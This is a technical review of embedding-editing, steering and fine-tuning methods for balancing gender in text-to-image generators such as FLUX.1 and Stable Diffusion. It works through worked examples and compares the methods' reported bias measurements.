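Some erasure methods come with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is LEACE, from *LEACE* (2023), which changes the embeddings as little as possible while making the average embedding the same for both groups:

E[x′ | male] = E[x′ | female]

Here x′ is the edited embedding and E stands for the average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict gender better than one that always gives the same answer. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection, which deletes a concept's direction, is the same as LEACE if the embeddings have an average of zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlations between their numbers.

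The guarantee doesn't determine where the shared average lies. LEACE leaves the overall average of the data unchanged. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 3 for every man and −1 for every woman, and 75% of the examples are men. The overall average is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, so LEACE moves everyone to 2. No classifier can now tell the men from the women, but 2 is much closer to the men's original value than to the women's. A generator that uses these embeddings as it did before would probably draw mostly men.

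The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the method. A generator is a nonlinear network, so it may be able to use gender information that a linear classifier misses. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found such information in debiased word embeddings. Words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover which gender they had leaned towards before debiasing.

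Even when men and women have equal averages, a linear classifier can sometimes predict gender perfectly within each occupation. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for male doctors and female nurses, and −1 for female doctors and male nurses. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 0, so the guarantee holds. But the number reveals the gender once the occupation is known, and a generator always has the occupation in its prompt. In practice, He and colleagues found such leakage in embeddings from four image models. After they applied LEACE, one attribute of the person remained partly predictable among pictures that shared another.

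They distinguish this from a simpler route, which they call imputation: guessing the attribute from the label alone. Let β be the share of men who have a certain job minus the share of women who have it. Someone who knows only whether a person has the job can then rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman with probability

½ + |β| / 2

counting ties as half. If 90% of the men in a set of training pictures are surgeons and 10% of the women are, β is 0.8 and the probability is 0.9. No edit to the gender component changes this, because it follows from the job. He and colleagues developed the idea to protect private information in medical images, but it describes the occupation term well. A network trained on those pictures can infer "man" from "surgeon" even if the embedding contains nothing else about gender.

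Trying to erase the occupation's association with gender too leads to a conflict, as He and colleagues prove. If the label and the attribute are correlated in the data, erasing the attribute across the whole dataset must either destroy what a linear classifier can learn about the label or leave the attribute readable within each label. For a generator, the first option would lose the difference between a surgeon and a nurse. Matched prompts avoid this conflict because each job appears equally often with each gender. The projection then leaves the job intact, along with whatever gender the generator associates with it.

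### Guidance and the first steps

Most generators also exaggerate what is in the prompt, through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the generator extends the difference between them. Chakraborty and colleagues give the formula as

ṽ = v(∅) + λ [v(c) − v(∅)]

where v(c) is the prediction with the prompt, v(∅) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and λ is the strength of the guidance. With λ = 1, the generator simply follows the prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 7.5 for all four of its models.

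Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better, but it can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. In an idealised version, it acts on the difference between the scores for "man" and "woman" in the same way as on the predictions:

s(guided) = s(∅) + λ [s(c) − s(∅)]

Suppose the generator draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and "a photo of a doctor" would give 60% men without guidance. The score differences are then 0 and 0.41. With guidance at λ = 7.5, the second becomes 3.04, which gives 95% men.

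If the generator draws 60% men both with and without the prompt, guidance leaves that share unchanged. Guidance therefore strengthens the occupation term and any trace of gender that projection leaves in the prompt, but not a default that the generator also has without the prompt. Real sampling follows this formula only approximately, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict any generator's Skew.

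The default gender is harder to correct because it is often set early. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a picture's layout is largely settled in the first 10–20% of the generation steps, and that the gender often is too. When they started with a prompt for one gender and then switched to a prompt for the other, three of the four generators produced the second gender in only 50–81% of the pictures.

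Starting from a neutral prompt also caused errors. When the generators began with "a person" and then switched to "a man" or "a woman", the requested gender appeared in 89–91% of the pictures, down from 97–100% with an ordinary prompt. In the other pictures, the generator's default person had apparently formed before the switch.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tried averaging the text embeddings for the man and the woman on FLUX.1-dev, using the average for the early steps before switching to the requested gender. Only 84% of the pictures showed that gender, and in the example they print, a female chef has become a man. Averaging the network's two predictions at each step, instead of the two embeddings, raised the figure to 98.6%. An average of the two embeddings evidently doesn't put the generator's output halfway between the genders, and can lead it to produce a man.

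## Calibration toward a balanced reference

Calibration can mean either of two additions to projection. The older kind gives matched prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", nearly the same embedding. The kind used in BioPro moves prompts that lean towards one gender to the other side of neutral. If a generator still draws mostly men after projection, its prompts need to move past neutral towards women, which the older kind of calibration can't do.

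### Making matched prompts coincide

Chuang and colleagues introduced calibration because a handful of prompts gives only a rough estimate of the gender directions. They choose the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

P₀ is ordinary projection, S is a set of matched pairs, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of the male and female prompts in a pair. The first term keeps P close to projection. The second penalises any distance that remains between the male and female versions of a prompt, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The solution is

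P* = P₀C, where C = (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The same matrix C solves a second problem. Take the embedding z₀ of "a photo of a doctor" and look for a new embedding z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵀzᵢ − zᵀzⱼ)²

This z should be about equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor" without moving far from z₀. The answer is z = Cz₀.

Calibration works well for classifiers. In one test, CLIP classified images of birds as waterbirds or landbirds against varying backgrounds. Accuracy for the hardest combination of bird and background was 39.6% without correction, 48.1% with projection alone, and 74.0% with both projection and calibration. A classifier only has to ignore the background, so it's enough to make the two versions of each prompt coincide.

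For generators, Chuang and colleagues dropped P₀ and used only C, because they wanted to balance gender in the pictures, not eliminate it. But C only weakens gender. In the earlier two-number example, the male and female doctors differ by (4, 0). With this one pair and λ = 1, C divides the first number by 17 and leaves the second unchanged, which moves "a photo of a doctor" from (1, 5) to about (0.06, 5). A larger λ brings the first number closer to zero but never past it. In real embeddings, C likewise shrinks the component along each direction in which the pairs differ, and shrinks it most where they differ most.

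C is therefore a softer form of projection. The toy generator drew 95% men for "doctor" before projection and 92% after, and C would give a share between the two.

Chuang and colleagues tested C on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with λ = 500. They computed C from 80 jobs, then generated pictures for those jobs and 20 others. The table gives the discrepancy for these pictures, with the equivalent average share of the more frequent gender in brackets.

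| Jobs | Labels from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 used to compute C | CLIP | 0.472 (83%) | 0.395 (78%) |
| 20 unseen | CLIP | 0.412 (79%) | 0.354 (75%) |
| 20 unseen | People | 0.472 (83%) | 0.372 (76%) |

The matrix carried over well to the unseen jobs, where it cut the average distance between matched male and female embeddings by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16. But the discrepancy in the pictures fell by only 14% as measured by CLIP and 21% as judged by people, so most of the skew evidently doesn't depend on the part of the embedding that C shrinks. The results also varied widely between jobs, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 both before and after, so some jobs must have come out fairly balanced while others still showed almost entirely one gender.

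### Equal distance from reference images

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs to define the balanced point. The method treats each prompt separately because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not match the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. Given "a picture of a nurse", a small language model writes "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse". The method then projects out the directions in which these differ from the original, along with the directions of general prompts about men and women.

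Next, BEND-VLM searches a collection of gender-labelled photographs for the 100 men and the 100 women most similar to the prompt, and averages the embeddings in each group. Call the averages μₘ and μ_f, and the projected prompt z′. The final embedding is the one closest to z′ that is equally similar to both averages. Gerych and colleagues give a longer formula for it, which simplifies to

z* = z′ − [(d · z′) / (d · d)] d, where d = μₘ − μ_f

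followed by rescaling to length one. This is projection again, except that the direction d comes from photographs instead of prompts.

The extra step can matter even when projection has set the gender number to zero. Suppose projection has moved the prompt to (0, 1), and the average photograph is (0.8, 0.6) for men and (−0.6, 0.8) for women. The prompt's similarity is 0.6 to the men and 0.8 to the women, so it is still closer to the women. The formula moves it to (0.14, 0.98), which has a similarity of 0.70 to both groups. Its gender number is now 0.14, on the male side of zero, where C could never have moved it.

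This works very well in image search. Gerych and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for negative words such as "delinquent". They compared the gender mix of the results with that of the whole collection using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match. With the smaller of two CLIP models, the imbalance was 0.133 without editing. Projection raised it to 0.340 and calibrated projection to 0.426, while BEND-VLM cut it to 0.006. With the larger model, both projection methods reduced the imbalance, but BEND-VLM again had the lowest, at 0.006.

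The reference photographs account for most of the gain. In searches for celebrities with a given hair colour, projection alone cut the imbalance from 0.140 to 0.094, equalising alone cut it to 0.036, and the two together cut it to 0.016. The result also depends on the choice of reference photographs, since the imbalance was 0.046 when they came from FairFace instead of the celebrity collection.

The projection step can worsen racial imbalance while reducing gender bias. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender bias from searches of FairFace, the racial imbalance of the results rose from 0.606 to 0.837 with projection, but was 0.594 when they equalised without projecting.

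Gerych and colleagues suggest passing the edited embedding to an image generator, but they tested only search, classification and captioning. Lin and colleagues later tried BEND-VLM on FLUX.1, where it lowered Skew by only about five points. The reduction was probably small because a generator doesn't choose images by their similarity to the query, as a search engine does. Making a query equally similar to photographs of men and women leads almost directly to balanced search results, but an embedding that CLIP measures as halfway between male and female nurses can still make a generator draw women nearly every time.

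### Putting some gender back

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, first remove gender from the prompt's embedding and then add some back. They start from training prompts with labelled genders, such as "a lady playing computer", and look for a set of directions to keep. If these directions are the columns of P, the method minimises

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Here Σ describes how the prompts' embeddings vary, and B has one row per gender, which points towards that gender's average embedding. The first term favours directions along which the prompts vary a lot, to preserve their content. The second penalises directions that separate the genders. An embedding x then becomes x′ = PPᵀx. Fu and colleagues tried keeping between 200 and 2,000 directions and found that keeping fewer made the pictures fairer but less faithful to the prompt.

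They then add noise along a gender direction:

x″ = x′ + εδν

The vector ν points from the average of all the prompts to the average for one gender. The number δ is drawn at random from the values that prompts of that gender have along ν, and ε sets the strength of this noise. Without the noise, people in the pictures could look too neutral. In one example, the prompt for a firefighter gave a clean-shaven man without noise and a bearded man with it. Neutral wording solves the problem for a captioner, but Fu and colleagues regard it as a defect when a man in a generated picture looks less masculine.

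FairImagen was tuned on 20 jobs and tested on 100 others with Stable Diffusion 3, which generated 12 pictures per job. The fairness score, which equals twice the share of the less frequent gender, rose from 0.167 to 0.56, so the more frequent gender's share fell from 92% to 72%. With only 12 pictures per job, a perfectly fair generator would average about 61% by chance. The closest rival among the automatic methods scored 0.547 for fairness, and FairImagen's lead over it is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds. An automatic measure of visual quality fell slightly, from 0.574 to 0.541.

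Both parts of the method seem necessary. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 0.455. The score fell to 0.136 without the projection, and to 0.167 when the noise had no particular direction. Adding the same fixed shift to every prompt gave only 0.242, as we would expect from the toy model, where "doctor" and "nurse" need shifts in opposite directions.

Fu and colleagues also varied ε from −5 to 15 for the firefighter prompt. Negative values produced mostly men and large positive values mostly women, but the changeover came slightly above zero. They attribute this to their training prompts, which described more men than women. Under the toy model, however, it would happen even with balanced training prompts, because a generator that associates firefighters with men needs a push towards women to reach an even mix. Repeating the experiment with "nurse" could distinguish the two explanations.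 The changeover should stay above zero if the training prompts are responsible, but move below zero if the generator's stereotypes are.

FairImagen also left "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith" mostly male, whereas a method that wrote genders into the prompts added women. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength, which is fair for a king of France, but the method doesn't check historical context. Perhaps the generator associates these prompts with men so strongly that FairImagen's adjustment is too weak to change the result. If so, an equally strong stereotype about a modern job would also remain.

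### Mapping one gender onto the other

BioPro's calibration pushes in a direction that depends on the job. For a neutral prompt that produces almost only women, Lin and colleagues minimise

‖P − P⊥‖² + λ‖PZ_f − Zₘ‖²

P⊥ is ordinary projection. The columns of Z_f are the embeddings of female prompts, and the columns of Zₘ are the embeddings of the matching male prompts. The prompts combine 13 sentence templates with 90 jobs. The first term keeps P close to projection, as in Chuang and colleagues' loss. The second term differs from theirs because it favors a P that maps female prompts to male ones instead of bringing the two together.

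To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to P to zero:

2(P − P⊥) + 2λ(PZ_f − Zₘ)Z_fᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

P(I + λZ_fZ_fᵀ) = P⊥ + λZₘZ_fᵀ

The matrix in brackets on the left always has an inverse, because Z_fZ_fᵀ has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive. The solution is therefore

P = (P⊥ + λZₘZ_fᵀ)(I + λZ_fZ_fᵀ)⁻¹

For prompts that produce mostly men, swap Zₘ and Z_f.

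Suppose there is only one pair, with Zₘ = (1, 1) and Z_f = (−1, 1), where the first number stands for gender and the second for everything else. Then P⊥ sets the first number to zero, and the two factors in the solution are

P⊥ + λZₘZ_fᵀ = [−λ, λ; −λ, 1 + λ]

(I + λZ_fZ_fᵀ)⁻¹ = [1 + λ, λ; λ, 1 + λ] / (1 + 2λ)

with a semicolon between rows. Multiplying them shows that P leaves the second number of an embedding (z₁, z₂) unchanged and replaces the first with

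[λ / (1 + 2λ)] × (z₂ − z₁)

The table gives the new gender number for three prompts, where positive values indicate a lean towards men. The neutral prompt starts out leaning towards women.

| Prompt | Original embedding | Projection (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "female nurse" | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
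| "male nurse" | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection reduces the gender component of "nurse" to zero, while calibration moves it past zero to the male side, as far as λ allows. Calibration can therefore produce an even mix of men and women from a generator that would still draw mostly women at zero.

The projection term is essential. Replacing P⊥ with zeros in the example, with λ still at 1, would move "nurse" to (0.5, 0.5) and halve the number that stands for everything else. When Lin and colleagues dropped the term, FLUX.1 produced only noise.

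### Why "a female nurse" still produces a woman

In the bottom two rows of the table, the female nurse ends up further on the male side than the neutral one, and the male nurse ends up at zero. If the generator had no other information, it would draw more men for "female nurse" than for "male nurse". BioPro adjusts these explicit prompts too. For generators, Lin and colleagues left out the threshold that protects clear photographs in captioning, because they saw almost no mistakes without it. Yet the mismatch rate for explicit prompts was only 0.2%. With 100 pictures for each of 20 explicit prompts, that would be 4 pictures in 2,000.

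The most likely explanation is FLUX.1's other text encoder, T5. Lin and colleagues applied the competing methods only to CLIP's output, and presumably did the same with BioPro. When they tried editing T5's output, the pictures lost their meaning or became much worse. T5 therefore still passes the word "woman" to the generator, which apparently outweighs the misleading signal from CLIP. A neutral prompt contains no such word, so the edit to CLIP's output can influence which gender appears.

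Results from SDXL, which has no T5 encoder, support this explanation. When Jung and colleagues applied Chuang and colleagues' method to SDXL, 42.5% of explicit prompts gave the wrong gender, whereas Lin and colleagues' version of the method caused no mismatches on FLUX.1. This isn't proof, because the two generators differ in other ways. BioPro's choice of matrix could also affect the result, since the paper gives no rule for which of the two matrices an explicit prompt receives. But the 0.2% rate is probably due more to FLUX.1's design than to the calibration, so it would be sensible to test explicit prompts before using BioPro on a generator with only CLIP encoders.

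The trouble with editing T5 may be specific to FLUX.1 or to the methods Lin and colleagues tried. Fu and colleagues report that a version of FairImagen using T5 instead of CLIP scored 0.572 on Stable Diffusion 3, about the same as the original version.

### Results on FLUX.1

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on the ten jobs they had used to test projection alone, again with 100 pictures each. The table gives Skew in percent.

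| Method | FLUX.1-dev, male jobs | Female jobs | All | FLUX.1-schnell, male jobs | Female jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.6 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Prompt-Projection | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| BEND-VLM | 80.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 97.6 | 93.4 |
| "Please avoid gender bias." | 75.4 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 78.2 | 100 | 89.1 |
| FairImagen | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 64.6 |
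| BioPro | 60.8 | 74.8 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |

A fair generator would have a Skew of about 54% with this many pictures. BioPro removed about 65% of the skew above that level on FLUX.1-dev and 86% on FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 53% and 76% for FairImagen. Projection alone barely lowered Skew, so nearly all of BioPro's improvement comes from calibration. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, with CLIPScore falling from 0.291 to 0.288 on FLUX.1-dev and to 0.290 on FLUX.1-schnell.

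Lin and colleagues describe the matrix in Prompt-Projection, Chuang and colleagues' method, as calibrated with matched pairs, so they seem to have used P* rather than projection alone. Prompt-Projection made almost no difference to overall Skew, as we would expect of a method that only makes prompts neutral.

BEND-VLM and adding "Please avoid gender bias" to the prompt both reduced Skew for male-stereotyped jobs, but either barely changed it or increased it for female-stereotyped ones. The simplest explanation is that both methods shift the images towards women regardless of the job. FairImagen and BioPro reduced Skew for both groups of jobs.

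### Setting the strength job by job

BioPro's results depend on a separate value of λ for each job, chosen because the strength of the bias varies. For male-stereotyped jobs the values run from 0.1 for "farmer" to 100 for "chef" and "police", and for female-stereotyped jobs they run from 1 to 4. "Driver" has a value of 1 on one generator and 50 on the other. (The table of settings names the two captioners at the top of its columns, apparently by mistake.)

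The test uses these same ten jobs, and Lin and colleagues don't describe a separate set for choosing λ. The scores therefore show how well BioPro can balance a job once someone has found a suitable λ for it, but not how well it would do on "plumber" or "librarian" with a value chosen in advance. If the competing methods used one setting for all jobs, the comparison also favours BioPro. FairImagen's own test, with 20 jobs for tuning and 100 others for measurement, is a better guide to what a user could expect from that method.

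Four of the five male-stereotyped test jobs (farmer, driver, banker and police) are also on the printed list of the 90 jobs used to compute the matrices, although Lin and colleagues say that none of the test jobs were among them. Chef and all five female-stereotyped jobs were new. BioPro did less well on the female-stereotyped jobs, especially on FLUX.1-dev. With five jobs in each group and hand-picked values of λ, it's hard to tell whether the overlap contributed to the difference.

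A user would also need to know which matrix to apply. The paper's example starts from a prompt that tends to produce women, and the settings are grouped by the job's stereotype, so the choice probably depends on the stereotype. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that SDXL draws mostly men even for many jobs that women usually do. On such a generator, choosing by stereotype would skew the images of those jobs even further towards men.

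The settings don't carry over easily to another set of training prompts either. In BioPro's formula, including every prompt pair twice has the same effect as doubling λ. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by dividing λ by the number of pairs.

None of these methods guarantees an even split of men and women in the pictures, because their formulas contain only embeddings. BEND-VLM guarantees equal similarity to two sets of photographs, and BioPro guarantees the best compromise between projection and a map from one gender to the other. The generator's balance point depends on how it responds to the job. In the toy model, "nurse" is balanced at g = 1.25. If the edit moves g to 1, 38% of the nurses are men, and at 1.5, 62% are.

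A linear map with a single λ is unlikely to balance the genders for every job. How far it moves a prompt depends on the position of the prompt's embedding, which may not match how strongly the generator associates the job with a gender. Choosing λ for each job avoids this problem, but someone has to generate pictures, count the men and women, and adjust λ. Skew is a poor guide for the adjustment because it doesn't show which gender is in the majority. BioPro's skew of 74.8% for female-stereotyped jobs on FLUX.1-dev could mean that λ was too low and the pictures still showed mostly women, or that it was too high and they showed mostly men.

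### Brightness as a test of the dial

Lin and colleagues also used λ to control how dark a picture is. FLUX.1 tends to draw a bright sky when given the prompt "a photo of the sky". They computed the projection from pairs of prompts, one for a light photo and one for a dark photo of the same subject, such as a river. The subjects came from a list of more than 100 words for landscapes, weather and other natural things. They tested the method on sky, sea, forest and grassland.

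In the example images, the unedited generator draws almost only brightly lit forests. With λ = 1 the light is moderate or the weather overcast, and with λ = 100 many of the forests are shown at night. The pictures still match their prompts, as the average CLIPScore rose from 0.272 to 0.274 on FLUX.1-dev and stayed at 0.278 on FLUX.1-schnell.

In the experiment, a higher λ moved the pictures further in the intended direction, which supports the idea that λ works as a dial. But brightness is an easier case than gender. Lin and colleagues list a λ of 1 for all four scenes, whereas their values for jobs differ by a factor of up to 1,000. They only wanted darker pictures, so they had no target proportion to reach. A small increase in λ can also make a single picture of a forest slightly darker. With gender, a small increase usually changes only how many seeds switch, and the person in any one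 picture still looks like the same gender, so the user has to count a large set of pictures to measure the effect.

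## Other ways to control the proportion

BioPro has to find the point at which a generator draws men and women equally often, and that point differs from job to job. A developer can avoid the search by picking a gender at random for each picture and naming it in the prompt. Generators follow explicit prompts well even though they balance neutral ones badly, so the mix of men and women depends mostly on the random choice.

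### Writing a gender into the prompt

Suppose a system adds "male" to a share q of its neutral prompts and "female" to the rest. If the generator draws the requested gender with probability aₘ for men and a_f for women, the share of men is

q × aₘ + (1 − q) × (1 − a_f)

If a generator always draws a man when asked for one, and draws a woman 95% of the time when asked for one, then q = 0.5 produces 52.5% men. Stereotypes about the job affect the result only through these errors, so the same q works for surgeons and nurses. A developer who wants 34% women sets q to 0.66.

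In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would draw a more diverse range of people when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. Users who asked for a person holding a sign then found words such as "female" on some of the signs, which suggested that the system was adding such words to prompts.

Rewriting prompts needs no access to the model's internals, but the system has to recognise which prompts are neutral. It can easily add "female" to "a medieval pope" by mistake. Choosing the gender at random also balances the proportion only over many images. A set of four pictures will show a single gender an eighth of the time, unless the system alternates between genders.

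Instructing the generator to avoid gender bias works much less well. Lin and colleagues tested such an instruction, ForcePrompt, on FLUX.1, and it lowered Skew by less than ten points. Even a generator that interpreted the instruction correctly would have trouble following it, because it produces each image separately, with no information about which gender the others show.

Fair Diffusion (Friedrich et al., 2023) chooses a gender without changing the prompt. It looks up the job in a table of known biases, runs the first steps of image generation normally, and then pushes each later step towards the chosen gender.

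Later tests of Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave conflicting results. In *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), the average share of the more frequent gender falls from 90% to 67%, while in *LightFair* (2025) it rises from about 87% to 90%. Both results are possible because the correction varies so much by job. In the *EquiSteer* test, doctors came out balanced, but 74% of pilots were women, up from 15%, and 84% of nurses were still women. Fair Diffusion's published settings leave the first 10 of 50 steps unchanged, and the gender in some pictures is already set by then, which may be part of the problem.

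### Picking a gender inside the network

EquiSteer, a method from Gaintseva and colleagues, also picks a gender for each picture, but it acts on the generator's cross-attention layers, which pass information from the prompt to each part of the unfinished picture.

To prepare, Gaintseva and colleagues take 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". They compute a steering vector for each gender, at every layer and step, from the differences between the paired prompts' cross-attention outputs. They also measure the outputs' average alignment with these vectors for prompts that state a gender and for neutral prompts, and set a threshold halfway between the two averages.

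To generate a picture, EquiSteer then does the following:

1. At the first step, it measures the alignment at one chosen layer. If the alignment with either gender exceeds the threshold, it treats the prompt as explicit and lets the generator run normally.
2. Otherwise it picks male or female with equal probability.
3. At every step and layer, it removes the existing gender component and adds the vector for the chosen gender.

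The third operation is

c′ = (I − UUᵀ)c + αs

where c is the cross-attention output, the columns of U span the gender directions, s is the steering vector, and α is the average alignment for explicit prompts. EquiSteer finally rescales the result to its original length. The first term is the familiar projection. The second makes the picture about as male or female as if the user had named a gender.

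In the toy model with a default and an occupation term, a strong random push needs no tuning for each job. Suppose that after projection we set the gender component g to +3 for a random half of the pictures and −3 for the other half. For "doctor", the generator then draws men in almost 100% of the first half and 3% of the second, or 51% overall. For "nurse", the shares are 97% and almost 0%, or 49% overall. If the push is only +1 or −1, "doctor" gives 81% men, because the push towards women is too weak to overcome the stereotype.

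Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight jobs with 1,000 pictures each. They measured the parity gap, the distance between a gender's share and one half:

| Generator | Gap before | Gap with EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.051 |
| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.075 |
| SANA | 0.473 | 0.097 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed an 87% reduction, meaning that the more frequent gender's share fell from 90% to 55%. The share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43%, and the share of women among technicians from 0.7% to 37.5%.

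In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the steering vector alone reduced the gap to 0.165, and adding projection reduced it to 0.095. But with both and no threshold, only 73% of the pictures for prompts like "a male nurse" showed a man. Adding the threshold restored this to more than 99% and also lowered the gap for neutral prompts to 0.051.

The threshold applies to the whole picture, so in a prompt like "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" can switch off the correction for the nurse too. On SANA, EquiSteer closed only 48% of the gap for prompts with several subjects or a more complex composition. Gaintseva and colleagues also acknowledge that the threshold sometimes misclassifies simple prompts, treating neutral ones as gendered or gendered ones as neutral. Prompts that name strongly stereotyped jobs seem most likely to be misclassified, since the generator may already respond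 to them much as it does to prompts that state a gender.

The EquiSteer paper also compares EquiSteer with FairImagen on SDXL, using FairImagen's own prompt format. Pooling the pictures from all jobs gave a gap of 0.098 for FairImagen and 0.008 for EquiSteer. Measuring each job separately and averaging the results gave larger gaps, 0.372 and 0.173, because opposite skews no longer cancelled out.

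### One correction for each job

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* also uses a steering vector, but the same one for every picture of a job. Its method, SAE Debias, works on the text encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Each number in the longer list is meant to stand for something more specific, so that an edit disturbs less of the prompt's other content.

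The researchers trained the autoencoder on 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. For each occupation they averaged the lists for men and for women and subtracted:

Δ = μ(male) − μ(female)

For a job outside the 28, they take a weighted average of the existing differences, giving more weight to those most similar to the new job. When someone enters a prompt, the method changes the embedding z of the job word to

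z′ = z + W(γΔ)

where W turns the long list back into an embedding and γ is a small negative number.

The edit barely changed the balance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Skew fell from 85.2% to 83.5% in a test with ten pictures for each of 83 jobs. A fair generator would score about 62%, so the method removed about 7% of the avoidable skew. On SDXL, the reported drop was more than six points, but the Inception Score, an automatic measure of picture quality and variety, also fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

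The sign of γ may be one reason for the small effect. Because Δ points from women to men and γ is negative, the formula as written moves every job towards women, which helps with "plumber" but is the wrong direction for "nurse". For explicit prompts, the error rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 0.84% to 0.06%, as we might expect from such a gentle edit.

### Steering a whole batch

SelfDebias, the method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025), pushes each picture in a direction that depends on the other pictures in its batch. It needs no definition of gender.

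To prepare, the researchers have the generator produce 2,000 pictures from a general prompt such as "a photo of a person" and record the activity at the middle of its network. They then train a small network to predict each finished picture's CLIP embedding from this activity, and sort the predictions into clusters. For faces, the two main clusters are roughly men and women.

During generation, SelfDebias estimates at each step how much every unfinished picture belongs to each cluster. It averages the estimates over the batch to get a distribution P and compares this with a target U:

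KL(P‖U) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Uⱼ)

It then adjusts the activity for each picture in the direction that reduces this number. If a batch would otherwise contain 80% men, the penalty is 0.19 for an equal target and 0.03 for a target of 70% men, so the second target leads to a much smaller adjustment. Pictures near the boundary between clusters are the most likely to switch.

On faces, the measured imbalance fell from 0.317 to 0.009, equivalent to reducing the larger gender's share from about 72% to 51%. Clusters from the general prompt also worked for jobs. For doctors, the imbalance fell from 0.78 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is an even mix and 1 is a single gender. Vardhana and colleagues illustrate a 70:30 target with one grid of pictures but give no measurements, so it's unclear how accurately the method reaches unequal targets.

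The preparation takes 3.63 hours for each family of prompts. After that, a picture takes 3.34 seconds instead of 1.78.

SelfDebias needs a batch of pictures. If a user asks for one picture with an equal target, a figure halfway between the two clusters scores well under the formula, and that figure might look androgynous. A whole batch could in principle have the same problem, since ten halfway figures have the same average as five men and five women. The method also has no step that detects prompts that specify a gender, so a batch for "a female doctor" would look unbalanced, and SelfDebias would presumably push some of the pictures towards men unless someone turned it off.

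SelfDebias doesn't need labels, which is useful when nobody knows what the bias is. For example, it reduced the share of scenes without people from 62.5% to 50% for the prompt "a peaceful moment". But a developer who wants gender balance has to check that the clusters correspond to gender.

### Retraining

A developer can also change the model's weights, so that the correction applies to every picture without extra work at generation time. In 2024, Shen, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to bring the mix of people in its pictures closer to a target mix. This optimises the actual output, but it takes a lot of computation because the training signal has to pass back through many generation steps. In Gaintseva and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reduced the parity gap from 0.403 to 0.264. Pictures of librarians were nearly balanced, but 81% of CEOs were still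 men.

*LightFair* avoids most of that cost by training only the text encoder. For each job, the generator first draws men and women from explicit prompts. The researchers average the CLIP embeddings of each group to get a male centre and a female centre, after reducing the influence of the background. They then fine-tune the encoder to minimise

ℓ = ℓₒ + λ₁ℓ_q + λ₂ℓ_r

The first term is half the difference between the neutral prompt's similarity to the male centre and its similarity to the female centre. The second makes "male doctor" match the pictures of men as closely as "female doctor" matches the pictures of women, and the third keeps the neutral prompt close to the pictures in general.

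The paper proves that equal distances give equal numbers of men and women, but the proof assumes that the chance of each gender depends only on the prompt's distance from that gender's centre. The results suggest this is only partly true. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the difference between the two genders' shares fell from 0.73 to 0.30, so the larger share fell from about 87% to 65%. For prompts that people wrote in their own words, the difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

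LightFair uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the generation steps and the retrained one afterwards, to protect picture quality. The paper justifies this by saying that gender appears late, while Chakraborty and colleagues found that it often appears early, but their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Chakraborty and colleagues could recognise the requested gender in 90% of the pictures after about 26% of the steps, so LightFair switches encoders at about the last useful moment. When its developers switched much later, the bias was about as high as without the retrained encoder.

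In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small layer that sits after CLIP's text encoder. They take 170,624 captions that mention people and use lists of gendered words to write three versions of each, such as "A person is eating salad", "A woman is eating salad" and "A man is eating salad". The layer learns to make the neutral version equally similar to the other two. Other terms in the training objective use the original captions to discourage it from changing anything else. The method doesn't require gender labels for the people in the pictures.

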